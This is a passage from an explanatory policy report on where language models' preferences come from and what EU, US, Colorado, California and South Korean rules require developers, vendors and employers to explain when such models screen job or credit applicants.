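# Explaining AI preferences: what regulators ask of companies that use AI, and what those companies can disclose

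## Who must explain an AI system's preferences, and what that could mean

In this report, an AI model has a preference if it repeatedly favours one answer, option, person or viewpoint over another, whether or not it has feelings. These preferences matter most when organisations use large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text) to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to or who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these organisations did not build the model they use, but legislators and government buyers in the European Union and the United States have begun to ask them and their suppliers to explain what it does. The demands differ in who must give the explanation, who receives it and what it must contain.

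Suppose a logistics company receives several hundred applications for a supervisor's post and ranks them with a screening product bought from a software vendor. The product sends each CV, with instructions, to a language model trained by a large AI company, and the model returns a score. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and Shen, 2026) reports that general-purpose models often do this work without being adapted to it, and that many of the models tested could not consistently select the more qualified candidates.

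The logistics company now receives three letters. A rejected applicant asks why the model scored her low. A regulator asks whether the ranking favours some groups over others. A federal agency that buys a freight-tracking assistant from the company, which runs on the same model, asks for evidence that the model has no political slant. The agency's request covers only the assistant, not the applicant ranking, because the White House budget office memorandum that requires the request, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative purposes.

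Disputes like the applicant's have already reached the courts. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). Workday is a vendor, so employers may not be the only ones who have to answer such claims.

### Developer, system provider and deployer

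Three companies are involved in producing the ranking. The developer trained the model. The system provider, here the software vendor, built a product on the model and put it on the market. The deployer, here the logistics company, uses that product in its own work.

The EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, group the developer and the vendor together as "providers", because each puts something on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. One company can be both. If the logistics company had built its own screening tool around the model instead of using the vendor's, it would also be a provider under the Act's wording, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

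The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 act on automated decisions, treats the same facts differently. Its term "developer" covers anyone who sells or licenses a tool that materially influences decisions about jobs, credit, housing and the like, which includes the vendor. A company that builds a tool for internal use and offers it to nobody else is not a developer. The company that trained the underlying model may not be one either, because a component maker counts only if it designed, marketed or otherwise offered the component for such decisions, and not if someone else built it in without its knowledge.

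Each company's ability to explain a model's preferences depends first on what it can see. The table shows what each company can usually see when a vendor accesses the model over the internet. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's conversation begins.

| | Developer | System provider | Deployer |
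|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds them | Only if the developer releases them | Only if the developer releases them |
| Training data | Knows what it used | What the developer discloses | What reaches it through the vendor or in public |
| Developer's system prompt | Wrote it | Only if the developer shares it | Only if the developer shares it |
| Vendor's system prompt | Depends on hosting and contract | Wrote it | Only if the vendor shares it |
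| Deployer's own instructions | Depends on hosting and contract | Usually, as they pass through its product | Wrote them |
| Logs | Depends on hosting and contract | Depends on the contract | Those the product lets it keep |
| Outputs | Depends on hosting and contract | Depends on the contract | Sees those it receives |

The applicant sees the outcome and whatever notice the law gives her.

The gap is widest for developers, at the top of the table. They know what data they used, what problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists all of this as information that outsiders lack. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness each year, finds that they still disclose least about training data. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites an average fall of 17 points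 in that index between 2024 and 2025.

Instructions are harder to see than the table suggests, because they come in layers. A vendor adds its system prompt to the developer's, and a customer may add more. Most parties see only the layer they wrote, as Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power*, and in some supply chains nobody is well placed to see them all. A deployer with access to the weights could run and test the model itself, but a personnel manager still could not read the model's preferences from a file of several billion numbers. Vought's memorandum advises agencies to avoid compelling vendors to hand over weights.

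### Where a preference comes from

A tendency to favour one applicant over another can enter at four points, under the control of different companies.

The first source of a model's preferences is its training data. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up the associations in that writing along with the grammar. If the collection pairs "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", the model will tend to do the same. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They compared the probability a model gave to a stereotyped sentence ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") with the probability it gave to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In one model, the preference for stereotyped sentences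 rose most steeply within about the first 7 per cent of pre-training and stayed roughly level afterwards. It also tended to be stronger where the training text paired the words more often.

But the data do not determine everything. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten small models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Overall bias scores on one benchmark varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for bias about physical appearance varied by more than 19. Even a developer that had every document could not trace that variation to anything it had chosen.

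Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, adds preferences through the judgements of people or through written examples of good answers. If the people who grade answers reward caution, the model comes to favour cautious answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested the effect with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and scored each resulting model as

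Agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ count the questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means equal alignment. When the models answered directly, on questions that the training had covered, they leaned further than their training sets did. Reasoning before the answer reduced this exaggeration, though the models still learned the lean. The preference also spread to smaller models that learned from the outputs of a leaning one, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer that trains on another model's outputs can therefore acquire a preference without having chosen it.

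How far post-training changes the treatment of job applicants is less clear. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. The only model from 2023 favoured the White names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they infer this from the models' behaviour across releases and did not vary the training themselves. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left stereotyped associations largely in place. The two results could both be right, since Yahia and colleagues measured which sentences small open models assign higher probability to, while Gao and colleagues measured yes-or-no hiring decisions by widely used models. Neither result gives an employer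 much help in explaining where its model's preference came from.

The developer's or vendor's system prompt is another source of an AI system's preferences. A vendor's standing instruction to value "immediate availability" will lower the ranking of candidates who have to give notice. The effects can also be less obvious. Neumann and colleagues placed statements about the user's identity, covering 50 demographic groups, in either the system prompt or a user message. All six commercial models they tested described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. In resource-allocation tasks, the placement could also change the models' rankings.

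The deployer's own instructions come last, and the logistics company cannot leave its suppliers to explain these. An employer that tells the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent may think it has only set a standard. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes tests that added such an instruction, along with company names and descriptions of company culture from public careers pages. The additions produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates, and simple instructions against bias, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer removed them. So the deployer knows its own instructions completely but may not know what effect they have in combination with the rest of the system.

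### Three meanings of "explain"

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's preferences may want to know what the developer intended, what tendencies have been measured in the model, or what caused a particular output. An honest answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

A developer's intentions for a model belong in a model specification, a written account of how the model should behave. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a description in the reports that developers of the most advanced models prepare. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* sets out its four parts: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. All four describe intended behavior, and a model can depart from it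 without anyone having decided that it should.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them. Letters from small models that run on an applicant's own laptop fared worst. In the most adverse pairing, the choice of writing tool alone displaced about two of every twenty-five strong candidates. The researchers traced most of the effect to style, such as readability and closeness to the wording of the job advertisement. Developers are unlikely to have written this preference for certain models' letters into a specification, and it came to light only through measurement.

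Developers report measurements mainly in model cards and system cards. A model card covers a model, while a system card usually also covers the product around it, including its safeguards, though developers use the two names loosely. According to Vought's memorandum, these cards typically contain a summary of training, the risks identified and the steps taken against them, and scores on standard tests. A card for a general-purpose model need not mention recruitment.

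Instructions for use come closer to what an employer needs. EU law will require the provider of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes CV-sorting software, to supply them to the deployer. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. Employers cannot yet rely on that duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for recruitment and the other uses on the same high-risk list, sixteen months later than originally planned.

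The rejected applicant wants to know why she was rejected, and a model's overall preference is not enough to establish that. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the 2023 model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The candidate with the White name advanced in 953 of those pairs and the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. The preference is real, and across thousands of applications some people would miss out on jobs because of it. Yet the name made no difference to the answer in about 94 per cent of pairs, so neither a Black applicant whom the model turned down nor the employer could tell from the gap alone whether her name had decided the outcome.

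Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal why it made a decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports that cues as slight as a college affiliation triggered biases that did not appear in the models' written reasoning. Experiments like those in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which have a model act as a recruiter to find out which parts of a profile it emphasises or overlooks, show patterns across many decisions, but not how the model reached any one of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says it is "often not possible to find out why an AI system" reached a decision, and gives hiring as an example.

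### What the rules ask for instead

The rules rarely use the word "preferences", which does not appear in Article 13 or Vought's memorandum. The closest term is probably "propensities" in the EU code, under which the law firm BCLP lists discriminatory bias and misalignment with human intent. Elsewhere, the rules use terms that describe decisions or products. Colorado's act refers to the "principal factors" behind an output, Article 13 to performance for specific groups, and the memorandum to "ideological neutrality".

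This vocabulary reflects five positions on what companies should have to disclose. The first is that people who lose a job, a loan or a benefit deserve reasons for the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Colorado's act will go part of the way toward requiring this from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The second, a supply-chain approach, relies on documents that pass from one company to the next. Developers who sign the transparency chapter of the EU code (European Commission, 2025), for example, commit to informing companies that build on their models. Third, supporters of published intentions want developers to state openly how a model should behave, so that others can check its conduct against the statement. Fourth, government buyers ask for evidence of neutrality, and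 since December 2025 US federal agencies have had to include that requirement in new contracts for language models. Fifth, opponents of compulsion would require less disclosure of all these kinds. They gained ground in 2026, when the EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado repealed its broader 2024 act a month before the June start date recorded in Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

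## Reasons owed to a person affected by a decision

The rejected applicant in the example asks why the model scored her low. The case for answering her is the same whatever kind of software did the scoring. People who are refused a job or a loan can challenge the decision only if they know what it was based on, such as a wrong employment date, a missing certificate or their postcode. US law has given refused borrowers a right to reasons since the 1970s. The European Union's data protection law and Colorado's 2026 act take a similar approach to decisions that software makes or influences.

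The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the argument most fully in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on credit scoring. EU law lets people contest certain automated decisions and give their point of view. The court reasoned that these rights would not fully protect people who did not understand the reasons for the decision. People also often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies from Austria's social affairs ministry.

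An employer that uses a language model to assess job applicants still owes them reasons, even if nobody can explain the model. The employer, not the applicant, chose the model, and if complexity were an excuse, employers with the least understandable tools would owe their applicants the least. An applicant doesn't need an account of the model's inner workings, just as employers have never had to describe what happened in a recruiter's brain. They could say that the recruiter wanted two years of supervisory experience and found eight months on the CV. If the applicant's CV showed three years, she could then prove the mistake. This only works if the stated reason is the real one, because a false reason would lead her to contest something that did not affect the decision.

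### Credit scores and the right to an explanation in Europe

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, give the applicant her main rights. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation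 that decides why and how to use her data.

The two articles seemed to leave a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU (2023) closed much of that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with credit scores. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

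If the judges had accepted that defence, OQ could not have obtained a real explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain, because it had decided nothing, and the lender would generally not have had the information. The court therefore held that a score can itself be a "decision". It found the word broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, since the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score by machine therefore counts as automated decision-making where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions covers it, and the judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law supplied one.

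The ruling concerned a credit agency, but the same gap exists in hiring. If the logistics company's recruiters interview only the people at the top of the ranking, they draw strongly on the score, and Article 22 may still apply even if a recruiter signs off on the decision. It is less certain who would owe the explanation. SCHUFA was a controller in its own right, but a software vendor that handles CVs only on an employer's instructions normally is not. The employer would then have to give the explanation, although the vendor and the developer hold most of the information.

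In February 2025, the CJEU settled most of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, made her look like a very good risk, although the operator had acted on the opposite result. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least by failing to justify withholding it. The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

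CK went back to court, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

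The EU judges asked for a simpler explanation. They compared the word "meaningful" across language versions of the GDPR and treated its different senses as complementary. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance, while the English and German words can also imply that the information is understandable. An explanation must be relevant, concise and easy to understand, and it must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is short or clear enough. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and the company must explain its system even if it is complicated.

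For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. In principle, a company using a language model can give this kind of explanation without looking inside the model. The logistics company could run the applicant's CV again with two more years of supervisory experience and see whether she would have reached the shortlist. This would be useful only if the model scored the same CV consistently.

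Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where it would compromise a business secret. The judges ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person receives. This protection works slowly. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, the courts were still deciding what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK about a €10 phone contract.

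The law behind both judgments may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the European Parliament was still considering them in mid-August 2026. The Commission's draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could also more easily refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could affect an applicant who wants an explanation as evidence for a discrimination claim.

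### The AI Act's separate right

The GDPR right applies only when a machine makes a decision alone or produces a score that someone relies on heavily. The EU AI Act covers more of the decisions that people make with a machine's help. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

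Article 86 covers almost all of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most where a human decision-maker puts the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer cannot avoid Article 86 by having a recruiter approve each ranking. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission judges whether a system is high-risk only by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement.

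It is harder to establish whether the right already applies. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the AI omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still gives August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that duties keep their existing dates unless the omnibus specifically addresses them.

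Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended law with the changes marked. The postponement in Article 113 to 2 December 2027, for recruitment and the other listed uses, covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the omnibus does not mention it. On this reading, people have had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026.

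Other provisions make that right doubtful in practice. The omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk until that rule applies. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list of uses in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems marketed before Chapter III's starting date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. Every screening product that employers use today was on the market before December 2027, so a literal reading leaves the rejected applicant without a claim under Article 86. This could remain true after 2027 for as long as the employer keeps the same product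 and nobody redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A court might read the exception more narrowly, reasoning that explaining a decision does not require anyone to rebuild an old product. But for now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if she can use the GDPR instead.

Under Article 26(11), deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. This duty belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027. Unless the GDPR or national law requires earlier notice, an applicant might have the right to an explanation for more than a year before anyone has to tell her that a system was used.

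According to Osborne Clarke's text, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the same list of fines does not include Article 86, so each member state sets its own penalty for refusing an explanation. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority.

### Specific reasons for refused credit in the United States

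American credit law applies whether or not a machine decided alone, a question that is disputed in Europe. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover refusals by a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the reasons or tell her that she can request them.

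Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing an applicant. The lender cannot simply tell her that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the regulation's official commentary, it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell her how long would have been enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The applicant therefore receives a short list that she can check against her own records. She usually learns less than CK should have learned under the European ruling, but she learns it within weeks and without going to court.

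The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample list if that item does not reflect the actual reason. Circulars give the bureau's interpretation of the law and do not bind lenders by themselves. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

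Under the bureau's reading, a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone would have to use a different model or make the decision another way. Rejected job applicants have no general federal right to an explanation, which is one reason state laws matter to them.

### Colorado from January 2027

The act Colorado passed in 2026 covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It protects Colorado residents, including job applicants, and anyone else whom a business in Colorado evaluates for access to an opportunity there. Some sectors have different rules. For example, insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most health-care organisations under federal privacy law have separate, lighter duties except when hiring.

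The act applies to a tool that "materially influences" a decision, a lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The logistics company's screening product would meet that test even if a recruiter read every CV. A tool would not meet it if it only summarised applications for a human reader, without producing a score or recommendation that influenced the outcome.

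Different people receive different information under the act, as the table shows for a job application.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, from the vendor | Intended uses and known harmful uses; categories of training data, as far as known; known limitations and risks; instructions for use, monitoring and human review; other information the employer reasonably needs for its own disclosures | From 1 January 2027, with notice of later material updates |
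| Applicant | Notice that the employer uses the tool, and how to find out more | Before the tool influences the decision |
| Rejected applicant | A plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it; an explanation of her rights; instructions for requesting more | Within 30 days of the decision |
| Rejected applicant who asks for more | The tool's name, version and developer; the types, categories and sources of personal data used | After her request |
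| Person who reviews the decision | The output's intended use and material limitations; categories of inputs; the principal factors behind the output | When carrying out a review |

The "principal factors" appear only in the last row. They are the closest thing to reasons in the act, which guarantees them to the reviewer but not to the applicant. She learns that a tool ranked her and what kinds of data it used, but the employer need not tell her that the ranking depended on her supervisory experience. The attorney general's rules may require more, but under the wording of the act, a rejected job applicant in Colorado gets less explanation than a refused borrower already gets under Regulation B. A lender need not send a second notice if its federal notice contains everything Colorado requires.

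The applicant's stronger right is to ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence available rather than simply default to the tool's output. The applicant can also have factual errors in her data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. If a wrong employment date led to a low score, she can have the date corrected but must rely on the review to address the score. The employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could matter a great deal to a company that rejects several hundred candidates for each post.

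The employer must tell her the tool's name, version and developer and the details of the personal data only to the extent that the vendor gives it the necessary information. An employer knows which CVs and forms it submitted, so this limit should matter mainly for version numbers and any data the vendor adds. The vendor, in turn, must describe the categories of training data only as far as it knows them, and it may know very little if it built its product on another company's language model.

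The act also excludes general chatbots, which answer questions or generate content in ordinary language, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in one of these decisions and their acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A developer can meet the second condition by writing such a policy. The exclusion may not protect a recruiter who pastes CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking, because the recruiter then intends the use that the policy forbids. The employer would probably owe the applicant the usual notices, while the chatbot's developer, which never offered the product for hiring, would owe the employer no documents.

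Vendors and employers must both keep records for at least three years. For employers, that period starts on the date of the decision, and the records may include version identifiers, change logs and documents showing what was done to reduce problems. The act does not specifically require employers to save the instructions they gave the model or the score the model returned. Without these, a reviewer two years later might know which version ranked the applicant but be unable to reconstruct what it did.

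The act does not require anyone to disclose a trade secret, but a vendor that withholds information must tell the employer, and an employer that withholds information must tell the applicant. Colorado differs most from the EU in how it handles these claims of secrecy. In the EU's Dun & Bradstreet case, the company had to submit its claim to an authority or court. A Colorado applicant learns that something was withheld but has no procedure of her own for challenging the claim.

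Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, with the vendor and the employer each liable for their share of the fault. The act also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of a full-time employee, so the state may not expect to inspect many explanations.

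The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures after a rejection and on human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. The rules may specify how to describe a tool's role and which details about personal data a company must provide, and may include examples for particular sectors. The attorney general may also clarify what "materially influence" means. The legislature expressly left the specific contents of the notice to these rules because it expected those contents to differ between, for example, a lender and a school.

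### California and South Korea

California's privacy agency adopted its own rules in 2025, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and has the authority to depart from the ranking. The logistics company could therefore be subject to Colorado's act but not California's rules, even with the same product and recruiter.

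Where California's rules do apply, they entitle the applicant to more information. A business must notify her before using the technology. If she asks, it must explain its purpose in using the technology, the logic by which the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and the outcome of the decision. This is closer to the European right than to Colorado's description of a tool's role, although California, like Colorado, lets companies protect trade secrets.

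California also gives people a right to opt out of automated decisions, with exceptions. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception safely, the employer needs to know how the tool treats different groups, but it does not have to share what it finds with the applicant.

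South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the data used to develop it. High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and loan screening. Operators must provide these explanations only as far as is technically feasible, a concession the EU judges refused to make for complex systems. The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so it clearly covers a vendor of screening software but may not cover an employer that only uses the software. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

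### The tendencies that individual reasons leave out

Each of these rights arises from a decision about one person, which limits what that person can learn about the model. Suppose the logistics company had used GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured candidates with White names in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A Black applicant might receive an accurate letter saying her CV showed too little supervisory experience. The letter would not mention the model's tendency, and none of these laws would require the company to disclose it.

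The GDPR explanation covers the procedure and principles that the company applied to an applicant's own data, and Regulation B covers the principal reasons for her own refusal. Colorado's act goes somewhat beyond the individual case, because a vendor must tell the employer about known limitations and risks, which could include a measured gap between racial groups. But the act does not require the vendor to look for such a gap, and the notice to the applicant need not mention one the vendor has found. South Korea's outline of the training data concerns the whole model, but it is a poor guide to how the model will treat two similar candidates.

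The expert in Vienna came closest to the missing information by asking for a year of scores alongside CK's own. With those scores and some facts about the people behind them, she could have looked for a pattern. The CJEU did not rule out such lists, but if they contain other people's data, the authority or court must review them first and decide how much to release. A regulator may therefore be able to see a tendency that the person harmed by it cannot. Rejected applicants could compare their letters, but they would still lack the records of the candidates who got interviews.

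## Documents passed from developer to deployer under the EU AI Act

A job applicant can learn little about a model's tendencies from her rejection letter, and the employer may not know much more. The EU AI Act requires the companies that trained the model and built the product to document their work and pass some of that information to the next company in the supply chain. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that also postponed the high-risk duties, amended this part of the Act in July 2026.

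The argument for this approach is that only a system's developer can describe it. A baker cannot tell from a sack of flour whether the mill also grinds nuts. The miller can print one warning on the sack, which saves every baker from paying for a laboratory test. The saving is much larger for a language model, which may end up in thousands of products. Without a legal requirement, a small vendor of screening software would have little bargaining power to get this information from the company whose model it rents.

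Documentation duties also make companies learn more about their products. A vendor that has to state how well its product ranks older applicants must first measure that performance, and a regulator or customer can later check the statement against the product's behaviour. The vendor also cannot write honest instructions for the employer if it knows nothing about the model behind its product. Oliver and Bommasani write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* that a vendor needs a good understanding of the model to meet its own duties under the Act.

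The argument is weaker for preferences that a model shows only in a particular deployment. In the hiring tests described earlier, racial and gender gaps appeared once researchers added details about the employer, and no developer could have listed those gaps in advance. The Act partly allows for this by giving each company in the chain its own duties and requiring employers to report some problems to the vendor.

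### The developer's two files

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare two files. The first contains the information listed in Annex XI and is for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The second contains the information listed in Annex XII and is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, such as the vendor of the screening product.

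In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, Annexes XI and XII both cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. Both also cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. Annex XI goes further by requiring the key design choices and the reasons for them, the quantity of data and how the developer selected it, methods for detecting identifiable biases where applicable, and computing power and energy use. It also requires the developer to record "what the model is designed to optimise for", a phrase that does not appear in Annex XII.

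Optimising a model means adjusting its weights so that it scores better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers. That measure shapes what the model comes to favour. A description of the measure is the closest either annex comes to an account of the preferences the developer tried to create, and the vendor has no express right to see that description.

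Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. Its Model Documentation Form has tick boxes beside each item for the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", meaning companies that build on the model. The items on what the model is designed to optimise for, and on how and why the developer made its main training decisions, are ticked only for the AI Office and national authorities. The items ticked for downstream providers are more practical, and include the model's name, its intended uses, the maximum length of inputs and the software needed to run it.

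Giving vendors the missing item might not help them much. In the form's sample answer, a developer first trains its model to predict the next word, then trains it on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. That description would fit many language models, regardless of which job applicants they favour. A developer could reveal more in the recommended 400 words, such as what it told its human graders to reward, but the form does not require that much detail.

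Developers hand over items from the Annex XI file only when the AI Office requests them, so officials may never see them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. A national authority investigating the screening product has to go through the AI Office, and everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The regulator in the example, who wants to know whether the ranking favours some groups, could therefore eventually obtain the developer's account of what it optimised for, but the logistics company could not use the same route.

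Annex XII is a minimum. Article 53 also requires the developer to give vendors enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Developers that sign the code agree to answer further requests from vendors when the information is necessary for these purposes, normally within 14 days. A vendor could argue that it can't complete its own paperwork without knowing what the model optimises for. The developer could reply that the answer is a trade secret, which Article 53 protects. And if the developer has never tested how its model treats job applicants, it will have no results to share.

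Developers of the most powerful models must record more. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. For these models, the Annex XI file must also describe the evaluations and their results in detail. Where applicable, it must describe adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and changes to the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Developers deliberately shape a model's preferences during alignment and fine-tuning, but Annex XII does not mention either. The code's separate safety chapter also covers intended behaviour for these models.

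### The vendor's file and instructions

Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor will have to produce two documents. Article 11 requires a technical file for the authorities, with the contents listed in Annex IV. The vendor must finish this file before selling the product, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which go to the employer.

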